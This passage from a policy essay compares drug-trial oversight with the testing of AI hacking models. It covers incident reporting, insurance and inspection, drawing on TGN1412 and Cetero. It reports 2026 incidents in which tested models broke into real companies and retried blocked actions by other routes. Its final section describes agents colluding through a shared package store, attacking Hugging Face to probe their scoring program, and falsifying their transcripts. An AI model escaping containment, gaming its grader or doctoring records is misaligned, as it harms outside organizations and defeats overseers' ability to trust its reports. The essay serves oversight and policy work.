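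Reading transcripts can still reveal problems that a connection test can't, such as a model attacking the wrong machine inside the network. Choosing runs by their warning signs would be more efficient than choosing them at random. A reviewer could start with runs in which the target went offline, the model tried to quit, or the work continued much longer than usual. All of Anthropic's break-ins happened in runs with at least 10 hours of active work. The lab should also check some runs without warning signs, as the TEMPER researchers did with trial sites, to learn whether it has chosen the right signs.

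### Stopping a run while it is happening

Even a perfect search of old transcripts cannot prevent damage that a model has already done to other people's systems. In August, Anthropic announced a classifier that monitors the company's own evaluations in real time. When it detects a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape, or unexpectedly gaining internet access, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

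Ending the task matters because a model may keep trying after a block. When Anthropic simulated what Mythos 5 would have done after auto mode stopped an action, the model often tried something similar another way. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company.

The rule for outside partners is slightly weaker. They must continuously monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity with a tool that has been given the scope of the exercise. If a run violates the scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the run. Read literally, this lets the model take a forbidden action before the monitor responds. That might be acceptable if the model has only opened a company's home page, but 15 systems installed the malicious package from Mythos 5 in less than an hour. Partners should also have to block actions that could do immediate harm, such as uploading files or logging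 in to an unlisted system.

Anthropic reports that its new monitors reliably catch the behavior in the incidents. But it built them after studying those incidents, so catching a future failure would be a harder test. A model could also escape through a flaw that leaves no obvious trace in its transcript, which is another reason to monitor the network separately.

Real-time monitoring will produce many false alarms. If a monitor wrongly stopped 1% of runs, a lab would see about 100 false alarms for every real break-in at Irregular's failure rate, but only ten interruptions in a set of 1,000 runs. At ten minutes each, staff could review these in under two hours and then repeat any runs they needed, which is little work to prevent an attack on an outsider.

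The greater danger is that staff who see false alarms every day start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic had a similar problem in training, where human reviewers sometimes treated warnings about flawed exercises as false positives and left the exercises in use too long. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. In an evaluation, the run should stay stopped until someone has compared the alarm with the network logs and recorded why it is safe to continue. That person should not be responsible for delivering the results on time.

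## Reporting a failure and compensating those harmed

Even after a run is stopped, any organization the model has broken into needs to know, so that it can change its passwords and check what the model did. Other labs using the same test environment need to know too. Drug sponsors have fixed deadlines for passing on bad news, and in Europe they must also have insurance or a similar arrangement to compensate participants they injure. The organizations hit in the 2026 tests at Irregular had no comparable protection.

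### Who hears about harm in a drug trial

An investigator who sees a serious adverse event tells the sponsor immediately. Section 312.32 of the US drug regulations sets the sponsor's deadlines, which depend on three tests. An event is serious if it involves, for example, death, hospitalization or lasting disability. It is unexpected if the investigator's brochure doesn't list it, or lists only a milder or vaguer version. It is a suspected reaction if there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it.

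When an event meets all three tests, the sponsor must notify the FDA and every participating investigator within 15 calendar days of determining that the information qualifies for reporting. If the reaction was fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor must notify the FDA within seven days of first receiving the information, so deliberating for longer doesn't extend that deadline. For example, if a sponsor learns on March 1 that a participant has died of liver failure and concludes on March 4 that the death qualifies, it must notify the FDA by March 8 and the investigators by March 19.

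Participating investigators include everyone the sponsor supplies with the drug, even for a different trial. A doctor testing the drug for asthma therefore learns about a death in an arthritis study. The 15-day rule also covers findings from animal or laboratory tests that suggest a significant risk to people, so a sponsor may have to send a warning before the drug has harmed any participant.

Under an explicit provision of the regulation, filing a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm. An AI rule would need the same provision, because a lab's lawyers might otherwise advise the lab to say as little as possible.

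The main complaint about these reports is that there are too many. Jarow and colleagues (2016) reviewed a sample of 160 expedited reports for the FDA's cancer office and judged only 14% to be informative. An investigator who receives many uninformative reports may overlook an important one.

In the EU, Article 52 of Regulation 536/2014 also requires a sponsor to notify the countries concerned within seven days of becoming aware of a serious breach of the regulation or the protocol. A breach is serious if it is likely to have a significant effect on participants' safety and rights or on the reliability of the data. This rule suits AI testing better than adverse event reporting does, because it applies even when nobody has been hurt. Under a similar rule for AI testing, the open connection at Irregular would have been reportable as soon as someone noticed it, even if no model had used it.

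### How quickly the labs gave notice

The table compares the disclosures at Irregular. Most dates come from the companies' own statements, but the date Anthropic disclosed its January case comes from Infosecurity Magazine.

| Lab and date of incident | When the lab knew | Notice to victims | Notice to Irregular's other clients | Public statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April onward | July 24 | July 27, though one of the three was still out of reach on July 30 | Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 and says it told all relevant labs in late July | July 30 |
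| Anthropic, January | August | By September 9 | No date published | September 9 |
| OpenAI, date not published | July 29 | By August 4 | Irregular also told OpenAI about related cases at other labs | August 4 |
| Meta, early July | Late July, by Irregular's account | No date published | No date published | August 5 |
| Google, May | Late July, by Irregular's account | By September 18 | No date published | September 18 |

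Anthropic tried to contact its first three victims over a weekend, three days after identifying the incidents and well within either drug-trial deadline. OpenAI went public six days after Irregular told it. No regulator required either company to act within seven days, so both did well by this measure.

Google took about seven weeks to say anything publicly. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), it felt that public disclosure was not required. Drug-trial rules partly support that position, because their deadlines are for telling regulators and investigators, not the press. Google hasn't published the more important date, which is when it told the three companies. Sabin reports only that Google's security team had contacted them. If it did so in July, the public silence did the victims little harm, but if it waited until September,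 they spent seven more weeks unaware that someone had been in their systems.

Meta's case has the same gap. Senator Blunt Rochester's office asked the company for a time-stamped timeline that included its notice to the victim, and for details of any notice to a federal agency. The senator set a September 7 deadline and called for federal disclosure obligations.

All these measurements start when the lab found out, which makes the labs look better. Anthropic's model broke into a third party's machine in January, and Anthropic discovered this in August. A seven-day deadline that starts on discovery would have made no difference during those seven months. The law firm Lowenstein points out that the party that caused the incident held the main evidence and examined it only after an unrelated event. The FDA's rule partly addresses this problem by requiring sponsors to promptly review safety information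 from any source. A rule for AI tests should similarly set a deadline for reviewing the network logs after each set of runs.

Telling a company late about a breach can also delay protection for its users. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded the email addresses and chat histories of a real company's users. Under EU data protection law, a company in that position generally has 72 hours to notify its regulator, but the period begins only when it becomes aware of the breach. If the lab doesn't tell the company, the users may never learn that their messages were downloaded.

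The notice also has to contain enough detail to be useful. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* faults Irregular's August account for giving no total number of incidents. Irregular says the affected parties received notice, but doesn't say when. It also treats the cases as one underlying issue rather than materially separate incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, replied that a shared root cause does not make several incidents one. He is right for the purpose of notice, since each victim has its own passwords to change. The UK's AI Security Institute did better with its own failure that summer, publishing the number of events, the models involved and the detection times.

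*OpenAI Has Sent Notices of Sketchy AI Behavior to Over 100 Organizations* (McKay, 2026) describes a wider review that OpenAI began after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI found more than 100 outside organizations that its models may have broken into or otherwise affected, though it considered none of these cases as severe as the Hugging Face attack. A lab that has to notify that many organizations needs a procedure, including a way to prove that its messages are genuine, because a company that never noticed a break-in may well mistake an email about it for a scam.

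### The duty to warn a contractor's other clients

Even if the drug-trial rules had applied to AI evaluations, no one would have had to warn OpenAI, Meta and Google about the open connection. Only Irregular knew which labs shared its network, and neither section 312.32 nor Article 52 requires a CRO that finds a fault in a shared system to tell its other clients. Such a requirement is the most important rule missing from the drug model.

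Irregular warned the other labs, apparently within days. Its clients were fortunate that it chose to, or that their contracts required it. They can't count on the next contractor doing the same, because it would have to tell its best customers that its product is faulty.

EU data protection law has a closer model. A company that processes personal data for a client must notify the client without undue delay after learning of a breach. But this protects only clients whose data the breach affected. Under a similar rule, a lab whose tests ran on the same open network without a break-in would not be notified, even though its next test might reach a real company's systems.

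For AI tests, the fault itself should therefore trigger the duty to report. A contractor that discovers an unintended route out of a test environment, or hears of one from a client, should suspend the scenario for everyone and, on the same day, warn every lab that has used it. The warning should say when the route was open, so that each lab knows which transcripts to search. Each lab would then have its own deadline for telling any victims it finds.

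Under the rule, if someone had read Anthropic's January 2026 transcript that month, all clients would have been warned before every other break-in with a published date. These include Anthropic's own incidents from April onward, Google's in May and Meta's in July.

The rule should also cover government evaluators. On July 28, the AI Security Institute discovered unsanctioned activity in its own hacking tests, but it didn't tell OpenAI until August 3. Two of the 19 events it identified involved an OpenAI model, and the rest involved another lab's model. In one of the two, OpenAI's model used an access token that the other lab's agent had left exposed on the internet. A six-day delay would meet the EU's deadline for drug trials, but OpenAI could have been running similar tests elsewhere during that time.

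Contracts can create duties between a contractor and its clients, but they can't easily protect strangers. Lowenstein advises companies to ask whether their agreements with model providers and evaluation vendors require notice of an incident that spreads from a vendor's environment into their own. That is sensible advice for a company with such agreements, but the company that Opus 4.7 attacked was a target only because its name resembled a fictional one. Only the law can give an organization like that a right to notice.

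### Would AI laws have required a report?

Three laws contain a duty to report AI incidents that might seem to cover the break-ins.

| Law | Deadline for a report | When the duty applies | Would it have covered the break-ins at Irregular? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 1, 2026 | Almost certainly not |
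| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | From January 1, 2027 | No, and it would probably not cover a repeat |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay, with limits of 2 to 15 days in the code of practice | Since August 2, 2025, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 | Unclear |

California's law requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definition covers four situations:

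- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

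A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The break-ins at Irregular caused no reported injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal its actions, so the clause on deception doesn't seem to apply either.

SB 53 also did not cover the more serious escape at OpenAI. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers the omission a mistake. His earlier bill, SB 1047, had a broader reporting duty with a 72-hour deadline, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked for a stronger law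 after the Hugging Face breach.

New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline but, as amended, closely follows California's definition. A break-in too small to count in California would therefore probably be too small in New York. The version New York's legislature first passed in 2025 also covered a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. But a lab could have argued that breaking into one poorly protected website did not show such a risk.

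The EU's duty is the hardest to interpret. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, companies must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office if they provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category that includes the most powerful models. Serious incidents include serious harm to property and violations of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If Opus 4.7 downloaded Europeans' private messages, that might count as such a violation. The voluntary code of practice for these companies is more specific and gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, but Meta refused.

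However, the Act exempts testing and development done before a model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A lab could argue that it was testing an unreleased model in what it believed was a sealed network. A regulator could reply that the network wasn't sealed, so the test took place in real-world conditions. The Act's drafters evidently had planned field trials in mind, and the wording doesn't settle whether the exemption covers a laboratory test that accidentally reaches outside systems.

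These laws also place their duties on the companies that develop models, so an evaluation contractor like Irregular doesn't have to report anything. The reports go to a government office, so the victims and the contractor's other clients may not hear about the failure. Lowering the threshold for harm, as Wiener's criticism implies, would give the state better information, but to protect outsiders, a law would also have to require the lab to notify them.

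A better trigger for reporting would be any unauthorized entry into an outside system by a model under test, regardless of the damage. This would produce far fewer pointless reports than the drug rule does. A drug sponsor has to judge whether the drug may have caused an illness that people also get without it, while a lab that finds the login in its own transcript can usually be sure its model was responsible.

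### The TGN1412 trial

Notifying victims lets them limit the damage, but someone still has to pay for it. The best-known sponsor that couldn't pay is TeGenero, a small German company with no products on sale. It hired Parexel, a large American CRO, to run the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that TeGenero hoped would treat rheumatoid arthritis and a form of leukemia. The trial took place at Parexel's unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London.

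On March 13, 2006, staff gave the drug TGN1412 to six healthy young men and a placebo to two others. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that had done no apparent harm to monkeys. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* (Suntharalingam et al., 2006), written by doctors who treated the men, describes what followed. Within 90 minutes, all six had a violent immune reaction, with headaches, muscle pain, nausea and falling blood pressure. Within 16 hours, they were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. Two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16. All six survived, but the worst affected, Ryan Wilson, lost his toes and parts of several fingers.

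The UK's drug regulator, the MHRA, had approved the trial and then investigated it. It found no errors in how the companies had made, diluted or administered the drug that could explain the reactions. Inspectors found some record-keeping failures, such as an incomplete written medical history for one volunteer, but concluded that these had not contributed to the reactions. The MHRA thought the most likely cause was a biological effect in humans that the earlier tests had not predicted. In December 2006, a separate expert group led by Gordon Duff recommended that sponsors of such high-risk drugs choose much more cautious starting doses and begin with sentinel dosing.

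These findings made it difficult for the injured men to win a negligence claim, which generally requires showing that someone failed to take reasonable care. The regulator had found no such failure behind the injuries. The sponsor, TeGenero, also filed for insolvency in July 2006, less than four months after the trial. Its insurance for the trial was reportedly limited to £2 million, or about £333,000 for each man, though some might need care for decades or develop illnesses later.

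UK law required TeGenero to arrange insurance or indemnity before the trial, and it did. But the law set no minimum amount, so a sponsor could comply with a policy too small for the worst outcome, when it would also be unable to pay the difference itself. The men's lawyers turned to Parexel, TeGenero's CRO, which had far more money and reportedly settled with them out of court on undisclosed terms. The CRO therefore ended up paying compensation, although TeGenero had been the sponsor.

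### Insurance and indemnity in drug trials

Article 76 of the EU regulation now requires every member state to have a system for compensating injured participants, through insurance, a guarantee or a similar arrangement suited to the nature and extent of the risk. Germany goes further, requiring at least €500,000 for each case of death or permanent inability to work, and its insurance must pay even when nobody is legally liable. Such no-fault cover would have suited the TGN1412 volunteers, who were obviously injured but had uncertain legal claims.

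The US has no such federal requirement. If a trial involves more than minimal risk, the researchers must tell participants whether any compensation or medical treatment is available for injuries, but they can say that there is none. However, the consent form can't ask participants to waive their right to sue for negligence.

An indemnity, which is different from insurance, is a promise in a contract that one party will cover certain losses of the other, usually including claims from outsiders. A drug sponsor typically indemnifies the CRO and the trial sites against claims that arise from the drug or from following the protocol. The CRO covers losses from its own negligence, often up to a fixed limit. This lets a CRO work on a dangerous drug without risking the whole company on a hazard it didn't create.

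An indemnity determines which of the two companies ultimately bears the cost. It doesn't necessarily give an injured outsider any right to payment, and it is useful only if the company that gave it can pay. Any indemnity from TeGenero would have been of little use to Parexel after TeGenero filed for insolvency in July 2006.

### What the 2026 victims could claim

The public knows almost nothing about compensation for the organizations that AI models broke into. Martin asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether any victim was considering legal action and whether law enforcement had contacted them. None answered those questions. Later in August, The Record reported that none of the companies had said publicly whether they had notified regulators.

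In their July and August accounts, Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular mention no payments. Anthropic wrote that it was working to repair the damage with the organizations it had reached. In a separate case, OpenAI gave Hugging Face privileged access to its models and helped it strengthen its defenses. Such help can be valuable, but the company that caused the harm decides how much to give.

A victim that sued would have a stronger claim than the TGN1412 volunteers in one respect. Anthropic and Irregular have both acknowledged missing safeguards, whereas the MHRA found no error that explained the men's injuries. But several obstacles remain, at least under US law:

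- A company is generally not liable for the negligence of an independent contractor it hires, although courts make exceptions for especially dangerous work. A lab could blame Irregular for the open connection, and Irregular could blame the lab for the prompt and the model.
- The main federal law against hacking requires intentional access without authorization. A lab that thought its network was sealed would say that it intended nothing of the kind, and courts have little experience with a model's own intentions.
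- Many states limit negligence claims for purely financial losses. A victim whose main cost was paying investigators might recover little.
- The lab and the contractor hold most of the evidence, as Lowenstein notes, while the victim may have to prove its case.

State AI law doesn't remove these obstacles. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California's legislators dropped liability provisions to get SB 53 passed, after lobbying by the technology industry.

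### Insuring people outside the contract

Unlike trial participants, the organizations hit in 2026 had no chance to ask beforehand who would pay if something went wrong. They were more like pedestrians struck by a car. Most countries require drivers to carry insurance for the people they might injure, and a similar requirement for dangerous AI tests would have several advantages over ordinary lawsuits.

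First, compulsory insurance would ensure there was money for compensation even if the responsible company failed. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025, at a valuation of $450 million. Irregular is far richer than TeGenero was, and the damage so far has apparently been modest. But California's threshold for catastrophic damage is $1 billion, more than twice that valuation. If a model shut down a hospital network or a payment system, the claims could exceed what a contractor of Irregular's size could pay. The largest labs could pay much more from their own funds, so compulsory insurance matters most for contractors and smaller developers.

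Insurance could also pay without proof of fault. Once the records showed that a model under test had entered the victim's systems, the policy could cover the reasonable costs of investigating the break-in, restoring the systems and notifying the victim's customers. The victim would claim directly from the insurer, and the lab and contractor could argue afterward about their shares under the indemnity clause. This would spare a small company from suing one of the world's richest firms over a bill of perhaps $50,000.

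An insurer also has a reason to check the evaluation before anything goes wrong. It could refuse cover without a recent connection test, or charge more if the model has internet access. Internet access puts far more outsiders at risk, so the difference in premium could be large. That would give a contractor in a hurry a financial reason to configure the isolation controls. For now, insurers would be guessing at the premium, because they have only a handful of incidents from which to estimate how often models escape and how much damage they do.

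Labs' and contractors' existing insurance may not cover this. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for harm from generative AI to commercial liability policies. Many cyber policies focus on attacks against the insured company's own systems, whereas here the company's model breaks into someone else's. An insurance requirement would have to state that the policy covers intrusions by a model during testing, including those the contractor's mistakes made possible.

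The minimum insurance coverage should apply to each incident and increase with the number of outsiders the model could reach. TeGenero's policy might have been adequate for one injured volunteer, but it had to cover six. A single faulty test environment can harm many organizations through several labs' models, and the malicious package from Claude Mythos 5 alone reached 15 systems. A policy with one overall limit could run out before all the victims had heard about the break-in.

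Insurance might make a lab less careful, but a large deductible would leave it paying for smaller accidents itself. The more serious limitation is that victims can't claim for a break-in they don't know about. Neither of the first two organizations Anthropic reached had detected the intrusion, so they would have had no reason to contact an insurer unless the lab had told them.

A lab could act without waiting for legislation. It could require its contractor to carry this insurance as a condition of the work, take out a matching policy for its own share, and have both policies written so that injured outsiders can claim on them directly.

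## Inspection by an outside authority

An insurer can refuse to cover a careless contractor and a lab can stop hiring it, but both depend on the contractor to show them its records. The FDA can demand access to a drug sponsor's or contract research organization's records. Its inspectors may visit, copy files and report problems that lead the agency to reject the data. Inspectors have exposed misconduct at individual laboratories that undermined the evidence for many companies' drugs. In one of the worst cases, however, routine visits missed the problem for years, until an employee tipped off the agency. No agency inspects AI evaluation contractors such as Irregular in this way.

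### How the FDA chooses whom to inspect

The FDA set up its Bioresearch Monitoring program in 1977 to protect trial participants and to check that research data are reliable. Its inspectors visit investigators, sponsors, contract research organizations (CROs), ethics committees and laboratories. When inspecting sponsors and CROs, they follow the instructions in FDA compliance program 7348.810, *Sponsors and Contract Research Organizations* (2021).

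The FDA has the authority to inspect contract research organizations (CROs), but no law requires it to. It doesn't keep a full list of them, according to *Clinical Research* (2024), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The FDA usually starts from a company's application to sell a drug. Its reviewers decide whether to inspect the sponsor or CRO behind the trials, considering how complex the study was, which patients took part, when the last inspection was and how it went, and whether anyone has alleged misconduct. To choose among the investigators, who may number in the hundreds, reviewers use a tool that ranks them on 23 risk factors, and they generally pick three to five.

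Because the process begins with an application, most inspections take place after the trial has ended. GAO estimates that 77% of inspections between fiscal 2012 and early 2023 supported the review of an application. The rest were routine surveillance, mostly of ethics committees, or for-cause inspections, which follow a complaint or incident. The FDA's drug center receives 600 to 800 reports of possible noncompliance a year, most from ethics committees, which must report noncompliance, and some from whistleblowers.

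An inspection of a sponsor can lead to an inspection of its CRO. The inspector asks for a list of every contractor and subcontractor, obtains the agreements that transferred any of the sponsor's obligations, and then checks whether the sponsor told the FDA about the transfer. The inspector also informs the FDA center that ordered the inspection, which decides whether to inspect the CRO as well.

### What inspectors see and what follows

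The FDA generally gives at least five days' notice, but it can arrive unannounced. Since a 2022 law clarified its powers, a firm under inspection must give inspectors access to its paper and electronic records, the computer systems that hold them, and the relevant premises and equipment. The FDA's *Processes and Practices Applicable to Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections* (2025) adds that the usual protections for trade secrets still apply, so inspectors can read confidential material but can't freely disclose it.

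When a sponsor has outsourced work to a CRO, the inspector examines how the two companies dealt with each other. FDA instructions cover how the sponsor chose the CRO, who had the final say on each task, whose procedures they followed, and what they did when something went wrong. The inspector may read their emails and meeting minutes. An inspector who asked the same questions about the Irregular tests could have found out fairly quickly whether anyone had agreed to close the internet connection.

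Inspectors don't judge whether the protocol was well designed or what the results mean scientifically. On routine visits, they confirm that the sponsor's audits took place but don't read the audit reports unless the center tells them to.

At the end of the visit, the inspector lists any significant deviations on a Form 483 and discusses them with the firm's managers. These observations are not the agency's final decision. If the firm sends an adequate response within 15 business days, the FDA may decide that less follow-up is needed. The inspector also writes a full report and recommends one of three classifications, but the relevant FDA center makes the final choice. The last column of the table comes from the FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics*.

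| Classification | What it means | Sponsor and CRO inspections, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No action indicated | The inspector found nothing objectionable, or nothing important enough to justify action | 83 |
| Voluntary action indicated | The inspector found objectionable conditions, but the FDA leaves the firm to correct them | 15 |
| Official action indicated | Participants faced serious risk, someone seriously compromised their rights, or the data are unreliable | 1 |

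For less serious violations, the FDA can send an untitled letter. It sends a warning letter, like those to Johnson & Johnson and ICON over ceftobiprole, when it thinks the firm can correct significant violations by taking specific steps. It can also reject data, seize the experimental drug, seek an injunction or a fine, or refer the case for prosecution. Rejecting data is especially powerful against a CRO because it also hurts the sponsors that hired it, which may have to repeat a rejected key study before they can sell the drug.

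### What the FDA finds

The FDA classified 1,076 inspections in fiscal 2024. Investigators at trial sites accounted for 609, and sponsors and CROs for 99. The most common problem among sponsors and CROs was failing to ensure that the trial was properly monitored and followed its plan. Others failed to submit a required application or safety report. FDLI's *Compliance Challenges for Clinical Research Sites*, which covers warning letters from fiscal 2019 to 2024, also lists departures from the protocol as the most frequent violation.

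Serious findings are rare in the FDA's inspections of sponsors and CROs, with only four of the 432 it classified over the five years to fiscal 2024 leading to official action. The agency separately counts inspections of bioequivalence studies, which test whether a generic drug reaches the bloodstream in the same way as the original. CROs run many of these studies. Together with studies of how the body absorbs a drug, they accounted for 137 inspections in fiscal 2024. The FDA found problems that called for voluntary action in 63 of those, or 46%, and took official action over one.

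The numbers may be low because most firms behave well, or because the agency is lenient. Between fiscal 2012 and 2020, reviewers at the FDA's drug center downgraded nearly 60% of the inspections for which inspectors had recommended official action. Six of the 15 inspectors GAO interviewed felt that some organizations were not being held to account. The reviewers sometimes had good reasons, such as documents that turned up after the inspector left, or a protocol so vague that the doctor hadn't technically violated it.

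A mild classification can also have serious consequences. According to a preliminary FDA analysis, reviewers recommended steps such as excluding data or requesting more information for 21% of the brand-name drug applications that received inspections between fiscal 2015 and 2019. Counting only official actions therefore understates the effect of inspections.

### Misconduct at Cetero

Cetero Research, a CRO whose Houston laboratory measured drug levels in volunteers' blood, shows what can happen when a contractor with many clients goes wrong.

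Cetero paid its Houston chemists by the number of runs, or sets of measurements, they completed in a day, and some doubled or tripled their income this way. Each run needed control samples, and if the controls gave a bad reading, the chemist was supposed to stop, record the failure, recalibrate the machine and start again. One employee, Cashton Briscoe, noticed that colleagues were swapping in control samples from other runs and changing dates on documents. He told the company in April 2009 and phoned the FDA in June, according to Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*.

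Patrick Stone, the FDA agent who took up the case, had inspected Cetero's laboratory many times in the previous decade. Other laboratories usually gave him piles of paper about failed tests and adjustments, but Cetero's records were remarkably clean. When he found gaps, staff would produce data that should have been in the files from the start. Stone said afterward that the FDA should have asked why something was always missing.

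Briscoe agreed to meet Stone but didn't turn up. Two days later, Cetero told the FDA that an employee had alleged misconduct and that it had hired an outside auditor. Cetero Research (2011) later stressed that it had investigated and reported the problem itself, which is true, but an employee had already gone to the FDA.

Stone and two colleagues inspected the laboratory in May 2010. Their Form 483, FDA (2010), describes how they identified false records using the times when staff entered the building with electronic cards. In at least 1,900 instances, a technician had arrived after supposedly starting to process samples. The false records affected several sponsors' studies. The inspectors also objected to a separate folder of "prep" runs, for which Cetero had no written procedures and nothing to confirm which samples it had used.

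The door records were persuasive because the chemists hadn't written them. An inspector of AI evaluations should look for evidence that neither the model nor the staff running the test can edit, such as a cloud company's bills or its logs of outgoing traffic. If the bill covered 1,200 runs and the contractor had handed over transcripts for only 1,000, the inspector would ask about the other 200.

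In July 2011, the FDA declared the Cetero laboratory's data from April 2005 to June 2010 unreliable, in an untitled letter, which is milder than a warning letter. About 100 drugs on sale in the US had relied at least partly on the laboratory's tests, and 81 of them were generics. The FDA's files were mostly on paper, and it couldn't tell from them which applications depended on Cetero, so it had to ask the drug companies.

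After further talks with Cetero, the agency narrowed its demands in April 2012. FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* divides the studies into three periods.

| When Cetero did the analysis | What the sponsor had to do |
|---|---|
| April 2005 to February 2008 | Reanalyze the stored samples if they were still usable, or else repeat the study |
| March 2008 to August 2009 | Have an independent auditor check all of Cetero's part of the study, and send the FDA the full report whatever it found |
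| September 2009 to June 2010 | Nothing more |

The third period began when Cetero ordered its staff to stop one kind of misconduct. The FDA was being fairly generous, because inspectors had found continuing deficiencies after the order.

The FDA followed up slowly. By the spring of 2013, six months after the last deadline, it had received the required submissions for 53 drugs and finished reviewing 21. It had withdrawn none of the drugs, even temporarily, while the EMA had pulled seven Cetero-tested medicines from the market. ProPublica found that the FDA had also approved a new drug tested at the laboratory after citing the laboratory for falsifying data.

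Janet Woodcock, who headed the FDA's drug center, defended the agency's caution, saying that withdrawing many drugs could alarm patients and that repeating the studies would mean experimenting on more people. The agency had found no differences between the generic drugs and the originals, and no sign that anyone had been harmed. Cetero's former lawyer said there was no evidence that any result was wrong. He blamed six chemists, whom Cetero had fired, and called the FDA's action overkill. The company went bankrupt in 2012, and its successor a year later.

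Woodcock's concern about repeating studies applies much less to AI tests. A lab that has kept the model can repeat a hacking test in days, without volunteers. An authority could therefore be stricter than the FDA was and require labs to repeat every test that a contractor ran on a faulty network, since a model that reached the internet may have used up its budget there instead of on the exercise. If the model is already on sale, the repeat would show whether its safeguards were based on a misleading score.

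But the authority would first need to know which models had gone through the faulty tests. Only Irregular had that information in July 2026, much as only the drug companies knew which applications relied on Cetero. A register linking each released model to the contractors and scenarios used in its safety tests would let an authority find the affected labs the same day.

### Other contractors with many clients

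Before the Cetero case, the FDA had questioned data that another CRO, MDS Pharma Services, produced at two Quebec facilities between 2000 and 2004. ProPublica reports that the agency told drug companies to redo many of the studies but didn't publicly identify the drugs.

The FDA acted faster against Semler, a contract research organization in Bangalore, India. FDA inspectors visited its laboratory in the fall of 2015 and found that someone had substituted and manipulated participants' samples, according to RAPS. In 2016, the agency told sponsors of approved drugs to repeat their studies at a different company.

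Spain's drug regulator inspected Synapse Labs, a contract research organization (CRO) in Pune, and found irregularities in its data. In December 2023 the EMA recommended suspending generic medicines that relied on Synapse's studies unless other evidence supported them, and it confirmed the recommendation in March 2024 after a re-examination. In June 2024 the FDA told companies that they would have to repeat their Synapse studies elsewhere.

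In all these cases, the clients had to deal with the consequences of a contractor's failures. That gives a sponsor a strong reason to check its CRO, but many smaller clients may each be able to check only a little. An independent inspector can look across all their studies and may notice a pattern that no single client could see.

### Few inspections and little publicity

The US health department's inspector general estimated in 2007 that the FDA had inspected about 1% of trial sites in the fiscal years 2000 to 2005. That figure is hard to update because the FDA has no complete list of sites. One of its databases lists more than 350,000 clinical investigators who have taken part in research since the 1990s, and the FDA carried out 609 inspections of investigators in fiscal 2024. Many of those listed are no longer active, so these numbers don't give a true annual rate, but they suggest that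 an investigator's chance of being inspected in any one year is still small.

The program is also understaffed. It had around 100 inspectors when GAO examined it, and an average of 11% of posts were vacant between fiscal 2018 and 2023. Inspectors complained about the pay and the travel. The number of clinical research inspections fell by nearly half after 2017, partly because of the pandemic. The FDA supplemented inspections with remote document reviews, but some inspectors noticed that the delay gave organizations time to edit or create records.

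The law also leaves gaps. When GAO reported in 2024, the rules for most bioequivalence studies of generic drugs didn't require anyone to follow the protocol or keep study records, so inspectors often couldn't cite a CRO that had done neither. The FDA had announced plans in 2020 to change the rules but had postponed its proposal five times.

Even when inspectors find serious problems, other researchers may not hear about them. In a 2015 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Charles Seife, a journalism professor at New York University, identified 57 published trials in which the FDA had found significant violations. Only three of the 78 articles based on those trials mentioned the problems. One doctor whose patients' samples went to Cetero learned about the FDA's doubts from a reporter, according to *Scientific American*.

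The FDA now publishes most of its inspection classifications in an online database, but someone reading a journal article wouldn't necessarily know to search it. An authority that inspects AI tests could avoid this problem by requiring a lab to correct its system card when an inspection casts doubt on a result in it.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach is the closest thing AI has had to a for-cause inspection. It concerned tests that OpenAI ran itself, but it shows how much outsiders can learn in a short time. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on site, and METR published its findings on August 26, 2026. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a detailed account by the IT firm noze, describes what they found.

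About 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages through OpenAI's internal store of software packages. They left more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had started with a hacking exercise that they could not solve as intended. The exercise's designers estimated that 30–40% of the targets had this fault. The agents looked for ways to trick the program that scored them, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

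Some agents had also learned to falsify their own transcripts, for example by making it appear that they had run a different command. METR found successful falsification in parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The falsification was small in scale, but anyone who inspects an AI test will have to consider that the model may have altered the evidence.

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning. It could redact non-public information, but METR wrote that it had noted every redaction important to its conclusions. METR didn't see OpenAI's own report before publishing.

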